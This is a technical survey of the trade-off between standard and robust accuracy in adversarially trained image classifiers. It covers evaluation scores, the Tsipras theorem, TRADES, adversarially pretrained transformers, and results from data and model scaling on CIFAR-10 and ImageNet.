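Using the plain average of SA and RA means assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs, and an undefended model can still score well. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) uses this average, which it calls Weighted Robust Accuracy, to compare training methods. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary ResNet-18 has an SA of 75.18% and an RA of 0% under AutoAttack, which average 37.59%. Adversarial training gives 56.16% and 19.76%, which average 37.96%. The averages are nearly equal, even though the ordinary model misclassifies every image under attack. When RA is measured with the single-step attack instead, the ordinary model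 has the higher average, 41.57% to 41.02%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder test set, the ordinary model has a higher average of standard accuracy (SA) and robust accuracy (RA) than one of the defended models, even when RA is measured under AutoAttack. The ordinary model averages 32.52%, with an SA of 65.03% and an RA of zero. Fair-ARD, which trains a small network to imitate a robust one, averages 32.08%, with an SA of 46.64% and an RA of 17.51%.

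#### The harmonic mean

Devaguptapu and colleagues proposed the harmonic mean,

2 · SA · RA / (SA + RA)

because it stays low whenever either accuracy is very low. It gives the ordinary CIFAR-100 model a score of 0 and the adversarially trained one 29.2%, which solves the problem with the average. But it creates another. The constant classifier scores 10% and SimCLR 1.3%, so a model that can't tell a frog from a lorry ranks above one that is right about nine ordinary images in ten.

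Devaguptapu and colleagues also give a weighted version for users who care more about one accuracy than the other:

(β² + 1) · SA · RA / (β² · SA + RA)

where a larger β gives RA more importance. With β = 0.1, RA gets about 1% of the weight, and SimCLR still scores only 37.6%. If attackers altered 1% of its inputs, it would classify 90.3% correctly. Estimating how common attacks are is therefore no help in choosing β.

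*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) uses another balanced score, called F1-robust, while *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses the geometric mean of SA and a measure of how large a perturbation the model provably withstands. The latter paper uses its score to pick one model from a group in which none beats another on both measures. This is reasonable as long as readers also see the two numbers behind the score, since using a different mean could change which model is picked.

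#### The ratio and attack success rate

The ratio RA/SA is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. Papers more often report its complement, the attack success rate (ASR). As Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write it,

RA = SA · (1 − ASR)

RoCL's ASR is 51.9%, and SimCLR's is 99.3%. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers ASR to RA because RA depends as much on a model's initial accuracy as on its intrinsic robustness. This is true, and ASR removes the initial accuracy. But users need that accuracy, and judged by ASR alone, a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfect, with an ASR of 0%. Boundary error alone has the same fault.

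Real models can also be misjudged this way. In the Tiny-ImageNet comparison, SCORE reached an SA of only 10.05%, presumably because training had gone wrong, and an RA of 5.97%. Yet its ASR of 40.6% is the lowest of all the methods tested. B-MTARD, the paper's own method, is far better on both accuracies (56.81% and 17.71%) but has an ASR of 68.8%. ASR works well for comparing attacks on the same model, where SA is constant.

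Readers also have to check what an ASR is a percentage of. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all test images. RoCL's ASR of 51.9% would become 43.4% if divided by all images, or 59.7% if the evaluator also counted images misclassified before the attack as successes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that some papers instead report the median size of a successful perturbation, which is even harder to compare with a success rate at a fixed budget.

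#### Reporting the pair

A reader can compute any of these scores from SA and RA, but can't recover both accuracies from a single score. Bunzel notes that most papers on robust models now report SA together with RA under a standard attack such as AutoAttack, and he keeps the two separate in his own benchmark because the trade-off has two dimensions. He wants papers to also report the SA of a comparable model without adversarial training, so that readers can see how much adversarial training lowered SA.

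The pair also gives accuracy at only two perturbation budgets, zero for SA and one other for RA. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy over the whole range of budgets, since a single budget may not fully reflect how a model behaves. In Kim and colleagues' results, for example, RoCL is hardly more robust at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning than with a clean linear head, but at 16/255 the fine-tuning raises its RA from 9.55% to 22.83%.

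### Models reported on standard accuracy alone

Papers on methods with feature-level adversaries, such as AdCo, usually don't report robust accuracy (RA), because these methods aim at generalisation to later tasks rather than robustness. Qi and Shah explain that the methods' developers want to show an improvement over other self-supervised methods, so they fine-tune or probe the encoder on clean ImageNet images and test it on clean images.

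*AdPE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to masked autoencoders, in which a vision transformer fills in hidden patches of a picture. Each patch comes with a vector that encodes its position. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so the network can often fill a gap by copying nearby patches, and it learns little from doing so. AdPE perturbs the position information, within a set limit, in whatever direction makes the missing patches harder to reconstruct, so the network has to rely on the picture as a whole. This is the same min-max scheme as adversarial training, but it leaves the pixel values unchanged and adds less than 1.5% to the computation.

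In Qi and Shah's ImageNet results with ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, AdPE reaches an SA of 84.4% after 1,600 passes through the data. Its base method, MAE+, a version of MAE that trains on several small crops of each picture, reaches 83.9%. A variant that perturbs the image itself with a single gradient step (FGSM) reaches 83.09%, below the base method's 83.51%. AdPE therefore raises SA while the FGSM variant lowers it, though the two changes are not strictly comparable because the runs in the FGSM comparison lasted only 400 passes.

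Standard accuracy (SA) is the right figure to report for someone who wants the most accurate encoder for ordinary pictures, but it is a poor guide to robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares ViT-B encoders fine-tuned on clean ImageNet pictures after several kinds of ordinary pretraining. MAE had an SA of 83.6%, and BEiT, which predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels, had 83.2%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5/255, accuracy fell to 14.3% for MAE and 25.0% for BEiT. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to MAE's pixel prediction, which makes it depend more on fine detail, where perturbations do most of their damage.

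The difference hardly matters for security, because AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced both models to 0.0%. AdPE's RA at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is probably close to zero too, since it is also a masked autoencoder that never trains on perturbed pixels. The FGSM variant's RA is harder to guess. Perturbing pixels during pretraining is the usual way to make an encoder robust, so the variant may have gained some robustness while losing 0.42 points of SA, though clean fine-tuning of the whole network could have removed that robustness.

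Attacking the finished classifier would be enough to test its robustness. *AEMIM* (2024), which also adds adversarial images to masked pretraining to improve generalisation, includes such a test. After ordinary fine-tuning, its model was considerably more accurate than MAE under 20 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, but less accurate than adversarially trained models.

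## Why training for robustness can lower standard accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, and a larger perturbation budget lowers it more. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reached 92.20% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Filling half of each training batch with clean images raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

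This was a surprise at the time because adversarial images are extra training images with correct labels, so many researchers saw adversarial training as a strong form of data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of images. It does work that way with little data. On small samples of MNIST, adversarially trained models had a higher SA than ordinary ones. But as Tsipras and colleagues added training images, the advantage shrank and then became a loss. They constructed an example showing that the data itself can cause such a loss, however good the training method.

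### One strong feature and many weak ones

The example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
- x₂ to x_{d+1} each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature, x₁, gives the right class 95% of the time, while a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses this average has an SA of 99.87%.

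Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is the mean for the other class. The averaging classifier is then wrong as often as it used to be right, so its RA is 0.13%.

The same attack can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has an SA and an RA of 95%, and its RA stays at 95% for any attack budget below 1. Its SA is 4.87 points lower than that of a classifier that averages the weak features, and its RA is 94.87 points higher.

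### The theorem

A classifier could also combine the strong feature with the weak ones, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination escapes the trade-off. Against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η,

if SA ≥ 1 − δ, then RA ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

where δ is a small error rate, not a perturbation. With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with an SA of 99% has δ = 0.01, so its RA is at most 19%. At an SA of 96% the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ attains.

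The proof depends on inputs where the strong and weak features point to different classes. On clean data, the weak features always follow the distribution of the correct class, while x₁ points to the wrong class on 5% of inputs. The classifier makes a mistake whenever it follows x₁ on one of these inputs, so to be wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, it can follow x₁ on at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% of them.

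After the attack, the weak features follow the distribution of the wrong class. On the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, x₁ and the weak features now disagree in a way that looks the same as a disagreement on clean inputs, so the classifier follows x₁ at most 20% of the time. It is therefore right on at most 0.95 × 20% = 19% of inputs. On the other 5%, both x₁ and the weak features indicate the wrong class. A classifier could get some of these right by choosing the opposite class, but doing the same on clean inputs would cause so many mistakes that its RA would fall overall.

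More training data would not help, because the bound holds for every classifier, including the one most accurate on clean inputs. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a standard kind of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives an SA above 99% and an RA below 1%, while adversarial training gives p for both. A weak feature with weight w adds ηw to the correct class's score on average, but the attacker can subtract εw. When ε is larger than η, the feature lowers that score on average under attack, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero.

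### Evidence for weak features in images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding further pixels raised SA and lowered RA, as the theory predicts. (Their accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier contain an error somewhere, since they give it a test RA of 74.65% and an SA of 70.05%, and RA cannot exceed SA.)

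In photographs, fine texture may have a similar role. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. Their SAs were 75.84% and 71.52%. The adversarially trained network became the more accurate of the two when the researchers repeatedly applied a median filter, which removes noise and weak edges but keeps strong outlines. It also did better on pictures with replaced textures, though both did badly (11.08% against 6.90%). It did worse on pictures with reversed colours (23.26% against 32.36%).

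These results fit the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture, a cue that helps on ordinary pictures but that small pixel changes can overwrite. They don't show how much of the 4.3-point loss in SA comes from relying less on texture.

It is less clear whether the idea carries over to encoders pretrained without labels. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, the non-robust features that help supervised classifiers are of little use in contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. In Kim and colleagues' tests, however, RoCL, which is adversarially pretrained without labels, has an SA 7.5 points below SimCLR's, a larger gap than that finding might suggest. Contrastive encoders may have different non-robust features from supervised classifiers, or RoCL may lose accuracy for some other reason.

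### The TRADES loss and its weight β

If a model has to give up some of one accuracy to gain the other, its developer needs a way to choose how much. Ordinary adversarial training has no setting for this except the budget, because its loss, L(f(x + δ), y), considers only attacked images. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues based on their division of robust error into natural and boundary error, has a separate term for each:

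loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for image x. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean image. The second is large if an allowed change to the image can shift the model's output far from what it was on the clean image, whether or not the clean image was classified correctly. A larger β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) puts more weight on keeping the output stable.

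To compute the second term, TRADES runs PGD to make the two outputs as different as possible. Like the backbone attack, this attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy of the image because the gradient at δ = 0 is zero. The second term doesn't use the label, so a developer can also estimate it on unlabelled images.

The example with strong and weak features shows how β changes which classifier is preferred. Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss is the natural error plus β times the boundary error. The averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.73%, while the classifier that uses only x₁ has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error. The averaging classifier therefore has the lower loss only when β is below about 0.05. The real loss replaces error counts with smooth functions that a computer can minimise, so the values of β used in practice are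 on a different scale.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, eight of which appear here. They measured RA with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| β | SA | RA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
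| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Each increase in β lowers SA and raises RA, but the gain in RA per point of SA lost is much smaller when β is large. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of RA for each point of SA lost. Raising it from 4 to 5 gains only a third of a point for each point lost, and the total gain of 0.39 points is hardly larger than the variation between training runs. A user who expects attackers to alter one image in twenty would get the highest expected accuracy from β = 0.1, while one who expects them to alter half of all images would do best with 2 or 3, which are almost tied.

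The severity of the trade-off depends on the task. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop is small because MNIST is an easier task.

Both accuracies also depend on the network. The larger WideResNet-34-10 with β = 6 reached an SA of 84.92% and an RA of 56.61%, both higher than those of the ResNet-18 with β = 3, 4 or 5. Changing β trades one accuracy against the other, but other choices, such as a larger network, can raise both. RobustBench's current CIFAR-10 leader beats every row of the table on both accuracies, even though its RA was measured with the harder AutoAttack. The 2019 results were therefore far from any limit that the data might impose.

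### Whether image classes are far enough apart

The theorem is correct for the data it describes, but researchers disagree about whether photographs are like that data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they are not. It measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them much larger than the perturbations researchers normally allow.

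Such distances would allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the result is less than r from the original and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier's answer stays correct. Both SA and RA are therefore 100%. The paper proves this using a function whose output changes only gradually with the input, and includes small demonstrations in which neural networks score highly on both measures for some of the datasets.

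Tsipras and colleagues' example has no such gap between classes. After the attack, an input of class +1 whose x₁ is −1 is indistinguishable from an ordinary input of class −1, so no classifier can get both right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* thus denies that the theorem's conditions hold for these image datasets, but does not contradict the theorem itself.

That is a strong argument against the trade-off being inherent to images, but it is a much weaker guide to what training will achieve, because the classifier in the proof needs access to every possible image of every class. A trained classifier has only the training images to compare against, and the one closest to a new image in raw pixel values often shows something else. The measured distances also come from a finite set of images, and new images could be closer together.

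Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. People are the usual example of classifiers that are both accurate and robust, but they score lower than neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, today's best models might still get part of their accuracy from such features, and would lose that part when trained to be robust.

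### Whether more data would remove the loss

Another explanation is that robust classifiers need more examples than ordinary ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied this using artificial data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. According to Tsipras and colleagues' summary, the number of examples needed for this data grows much faster with the number of features for a robust classifier than for an ordinary one. With unlimited examples, a classifier can be both robust and accurate on this data, so the trade-off disappears.

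In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that training for robustness can lower standard accuracy when data is scarce. They studied linear regression in a setting where the best possible predictor was both accurate and robust, and added perturbed training points with correct labels. With few original points, fitting the added ones could distort the predictor elsewhere and raise its error on ordinary inputs. With enough data the distortion disappeared, and unlabelled data could supply much of the missing data.

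Neither result contradicts Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because both concern data for which a robust and accurate predictor exists. They offer a different cause for the accuracy loss seen on real images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concluded that the amount of training data is very important for robustness. It mostly used networks built so that their scores can never change by more than the input does. If the top score leads by enough, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. The accuracies count only answers certified in this way, so they are lower bounds on RA.

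If limited data is the only cause, the loss of SA should shrink towards zero with very large training sets, but some of the loss should remain if images have useful features that an attacker can reverse.

Tsipras and colleagues' experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The loss appeared only as they added data, which seems to favour the second explanation. But they stopped at the full size of each benchmark, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10, and a loss at that size is also consistent with the limited-data explanation.

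### When a model is too stable

A model can also lose accuracy if its output stays the same when the correct label changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to handwritten digits that turned them into different digits to a human reader, but robust models still gave the original labels.

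If a perturbation budget is large enough to change an image's true class, adversarial training teaches the model to keep predicting the original class even when it is no longer correct. Robust accuracy (RA), as usually defined, counts this mistake as correct because the altered image keeps the original's label. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which labels every image "frog". Zhang and colleagues note that in their example of alternating labels on a line, TRADES tends towards a constant classifier as β grows without limit.

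This argument adds a second source of conflict but doesn't affect the theorem, because in Tsipras and colleagues' example the attacker changes only the weak evidence and the label stays the same. How far Tramèr and colleagues' objection applies to images depends on the attack budget. Tsipras and colleagues also ran attacks with large ℓ∞ budgets (0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST) to make the changes visible. Against adversarially trained models, these attacks often produced images that looked like another class, and Tsipras and colleagues say that perturbations of this size could change what an image shows.

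For CIFAR-10, 0.125 is about four times the usual budget of 8/255, so the usual budget is probably small enough to avoid excessive stability. But for MNIST, 0.3 is the budget they and many others use for ordinary adversarial training. Excessive stability is therefore a serious concern for robust MNIST models, but it is less likely to explain the accuracy that CIFAR-10 models lose at 8/255.

### Theory of adversarially pretrained transformers

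The arguments so far concern models trained for a single task. Two recent papers prove versions of the trade-off for models that are adversarially pretrained on many tasks and then adapt to new ones. Both study in-context learning, in which a transformer adapts to a new task without changing its weights. It receives some labelled examples of the task, called demonstrations, along with the input to classify. The attacker can alter this input but not the demonstrations.

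Both papers use linear transformers to make proofs possible. These models leave out the softmax step that sets how much attention practical transformers give each part of the input. The tasks have two classes, and the inputs are lists of numbers drawn from simple distributions.

#### Separate strong and weak features

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) analyses a single-layer transformer. In each pretraining task, one feature equals the label and all the others are weakly related to it. The feature that equals the label differs from task to task, so the model has to find it from the demonstrations.

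After ordinary pretraining, the best weights make the model add up all the features of the input equally. After adversarial pretraining with a moderate ℓ∞ budget, the model gives each feature a weight roughly proportional to its average strength in the demonstrations. A feature 20 times weaker than another then contributes 400 times less to the answer instead of 20 times less. If the attacker's budget is about the size of a weak feature, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable when there are around 20 weak features for each strong one. The adversarially pretrained model stays robust up to around 400. (Both numbers leave out constant factors.)

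The same weighting lowers SA when the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Suppose there is one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and n weak ones, which are always right but 20 times smaller. When the strong feature is wrong, the ordinary model is still right if n is more than 20, because the weak features outweigh the strong one. In the adversarially pretrained model, the strong feature counts as much as 0.9 × 400 = 360 weak ones. So if n is between 20 and 360, the adversarially pretrained model is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, while the ordinary model is always right on them. Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off therefore also appears in a model that has never trained on the task.

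When the budget is large enough, the transformer's best weights are all zero, and it gives no useful answer. With 1,000 weak features of size at most 0.1, this happens at budgets above about 0.27. Yet a simple rule, taking the sign of the largest feature, would solve all the pretraining tasks for budgets of up to 0.5. The failure therefore comes from the limits of a one-layer linear network. Real models might similarly lose some accuracy because of their architecture, even where a better classifier exists.

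Kumano and colleagues also tested their transformer on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Adversarial pretraining raised average robust accuracy from 21% to 34% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, and lowered standard accuracy from 68% to 64%. They acknowledge that features in real data range gradually from strong to weak, whereas their proofs assume a clear division between the two.

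#### Gaussian mixtures and unlimited data

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, from October 2026, removes that division and allows several layers. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, and the two classes are centred on opposite sides of zero. Features can have any average strength and any variance. Tasks differ only by a random rotation of the features, and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is smaller than the distance from zero to either centre.

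For independent features with averages μᵢ and variances vᵢ, the classifier with the highest possible SA gives feature i the weight μᵢ/vᵢ, so it relies heavily on features that vary little. The classifier with the highest possible RA uses

μᵢ / (vᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. When τ is large, differences in variance hardly matter, and each weight depends mainly on how strong the feature is.

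Suppose one feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, while another has an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 30, which give an SA of 99.9%. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.58 reduces this classifier's RA to 0.9%. For that budget τ is 1, so the most robust weights are 0.5 and about 0.3, which give an RA of 69% and an SA of 88%. The calculation uses the exact distributions, so a shortage of data did not cause the 12-point drop in SA.

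The paper proves that this loss also occurs in the transformer. Even with unlimited pretraining tasks and demonstrations, the adversarially pretrained model has lower standard accuracy than the best possible classifier whenever the useful features differ in variance. If they all have the same variance, adding τ divides every weight by the same number, so the answers stay the same and robustness does not lower standard accuracy.

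Limited data can add to the problem. The paper also considers tasks with many features and an attacker strong enough to cancel most of the difference between the classes. In these tasks, ordinary prediction needs only one demonstration to come within a fixed distance of the best possible accuracy, while robust prediction needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square root of the number of features. Both explanations of the trade-off can therefore be true of the same model.

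The proof shows that limited data can't fully explain the drop in standard accuracy for this family of tasks, but it doesn't show the same for photographs. Normal distributions extend without limit, so the two classes always overlap and the argument based on well-separated image classes doesn't apply. If real image classes are as far apart as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured, unlimited data might still eliminate the drop for images.

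The paper's experiments on real images used six-layer transformers with the softmax step included. On two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised average RA from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered SA from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised RA from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered SA from 78.0% to 74.6%. There were five training runs of each kind, with standard deviations of almost 4 points, so the Caltech-256 loss of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. The Tiny ImageNet loss is too large for that, but it could still have either cause because the training data were finite.

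## How much standard accuracy robust models lose, and what reduces the loss

The best ordinary model gets 0.5% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, and the best adversarially trained one gets about 4% wrong. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model gets 9% wrong, and the most robust model on RobustBench gets 21% wrong. Both gaps used to be much wider. Most of the improvement has come from more training images, larger networks and longer training, which have also raised robust accuracy.

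### The loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table compares ordinary models with adversarially trained ones from different years. The records for ordinary models come from Bunzel. The CIFAR-10 results come from RobustBench, except for a vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 CIFAR-10 model is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). The other ImageNet models are listed in Croce and colleagues' collection of downloadable networks. RA is accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

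| Test set | Model | SA | RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best ordinary model | 99.50% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet variant with 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
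| ImageNet | Best ordinary model | 91.00% | – |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet | MIMIR, a large transformer with masked pretraining | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Which model is most robust on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse model first, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack lowers this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' model.

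The leaderboard is also out of date. Bunzel notes that, as of July 2026, its newest model was from 2024. It doesn't list Wu and colleagues' transformer, which has higher standard and robust accuracy than the top-ranked model.

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much standard accuracy (SA) is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary model usually has a better architecture too. Bunzel therefore also pairs robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The average loss of SA is 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match and 8.5 points for the 30 ImageNet models. The average loss is 14.0 points for ten models on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

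These averages include many old models. The average robust ImageNet model published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of the time. For models published in 2024, the difference was under 14 points, even though the best ordinary model's accuracy had risen from 87.54% to 91.00%.

### More images, real and generated

Several RobustBench models share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture but were trained on different images. The first two in this table come from the same paper, so they give the cleanest comparison.

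| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | SA | RA (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| Extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Extra real images raised SA by 5.8 points and RA by 8.7. The two models with generated images suggest that quality matters more than quantity. Both used diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, but the later model had half as many images and scored about 4.5 points higher on both accuracies. (The two papers' training methods may account for some of this.)

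Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training the same. They used ViT-B/2, a vision transformer that cuts each picture into 2 × 2-pixel patches, and measured RA with 40 steps of PGD. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, SA was 77.16% and RA was 56.85%. With 90% generated images, SA rose to 94.40% and RA to 73.77%. Training on generated images alone gave almost the same results, 94.41% and 73.56%.

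Gains this large fit the theory that robust models lose accuracy because they train on too few examples, but don't prove it, because an ordinary transformer also does badly with only 50,000 images. To measure how far the generated images reduced the loss, someone would have to train an ordinary ViT-B/2 on the same mixture and see how much its SA rose.

The trade-off between standard accuracy (SA) and robust accuracy (RA) can also become milder with plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained 2.4 points of RA and lost 3.5 points of SA when they raised β from 2 to 5, where β is the weight that TRADES puts on stable outputs. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with TRADES on 50 million generated images, the same change lowered SA from 95.21% to 93.39% and RA from 71.22% to 70.98%. RA was highest at β = 3, at 71.31%, so copying a larger β from older work would have lowered SA without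 improving RA.

### Larger models and longer training

A larger network mainly improves robust accuracy. RobustBench lists three networks from one paper, all trained on 100 million generated images. From the smallest, a ResNet-18 variant, to the largest, a WideResNet-70-16, standard accuracy rises only from 87.35% to 88.74%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 58.63% to 66.11%.

Transformers benefit from longer training as well as from size. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ViT-B/2 reached an SA of 94.35% and an RA of 71.31% after 2,000 epochs. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 94.75% and 72.17% in the same number of epochs, but ViT-B/2 did slightly better than that when trained three times as long, reaching 94.92% and 72.52%. ViT-L/2 set the record of 95.76% and 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

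The gains in standard and robust accuracy differed more on CIFAR-100. ViT-L/2 had a standard accuracy of 82.45%, 7.2 points above the best WideResNet on RobustBench (75.22%), but its robust accuracy was only 1.4 points higher.

Earlier transformers had done worse than WideResNets on these small test sets, which may have been partly due to the training method. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, its standard accuracy was 75.06%, compared with 94.35% using the Lion optimiser. A WideResNet did about equally well with either optimiser.

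#### AdvXL

Adversarial training on web-scale data is expensive because every image needs an attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the cost with a method called AdvXL, which has two stages:

1. A long pretraining stage uses small images, 112 × 112 pixels, and a single attack step per image.
2. A much shorter fine-tuning stage uses full-size images, 224 × 224 pixels, and three attack steps.

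A small image has a quarter as many patches for the transformer to process. Wang, Li and colleagues compared pretraining on small and full-size images on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, and measured RA with 20 steps of PGD. Pretraining on full-size images gave an SA of 75.5% and an RA of 54.5%. Pretraining on small ones gave 73.0% and 52.5% with about a quarter of the computation. Without the second stage, the small-image model had an SA of only 68.5% and an RA of 39.3%.

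Pretraining with one attack step instead of three halved the computation for that stage, raised SA from 71.8% to 73.0%, and left RA unchanged at 52.5%. Fine-tuning with one step instead of three raised SA from 73.0% to 75.0% but lowered RA from 52.5% to 50.6%.

These savings made it possible to train a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. The largest earlier models had about 200 million parameters. Since the web images had no class labels, a frozen text encoder turned each caption into a vector, and the image encoder learned to match attacked images to their captions. The model reached an RA of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 11 points above both the previous record and MIMIR. The test used 5,000 images, so its standard error is about 0.6 points.

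#### A limit to scaling

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and level off at around 90%. They also showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. Some of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels.

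If that estimate is right, attacks within a budget of 8/255 sometimes change an image's correct label, and a model shouldn't be expected to reach an RA of 100%. But the human study was small. The best models are also still about 15 points below the predicted limit, so most of their current failures under attack are errors on images whose correct label hasn't changed.

### Combining a robust model with an ordinary one

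Another way to recover SA is to combine the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. MixedNUTS does this without further training. The table gives the lowest known RA for each mixture, which for CIFAR-10 comes from an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures are from RobustBench, and the ImageNet figures are from Croce and colleagues. Each listed robust model has the same architecture as the robust half of the mixture, but not necessarily the same weights.

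| Test set | SA, robust model | RA, robust model | SA, MixedNUTS | RA, MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
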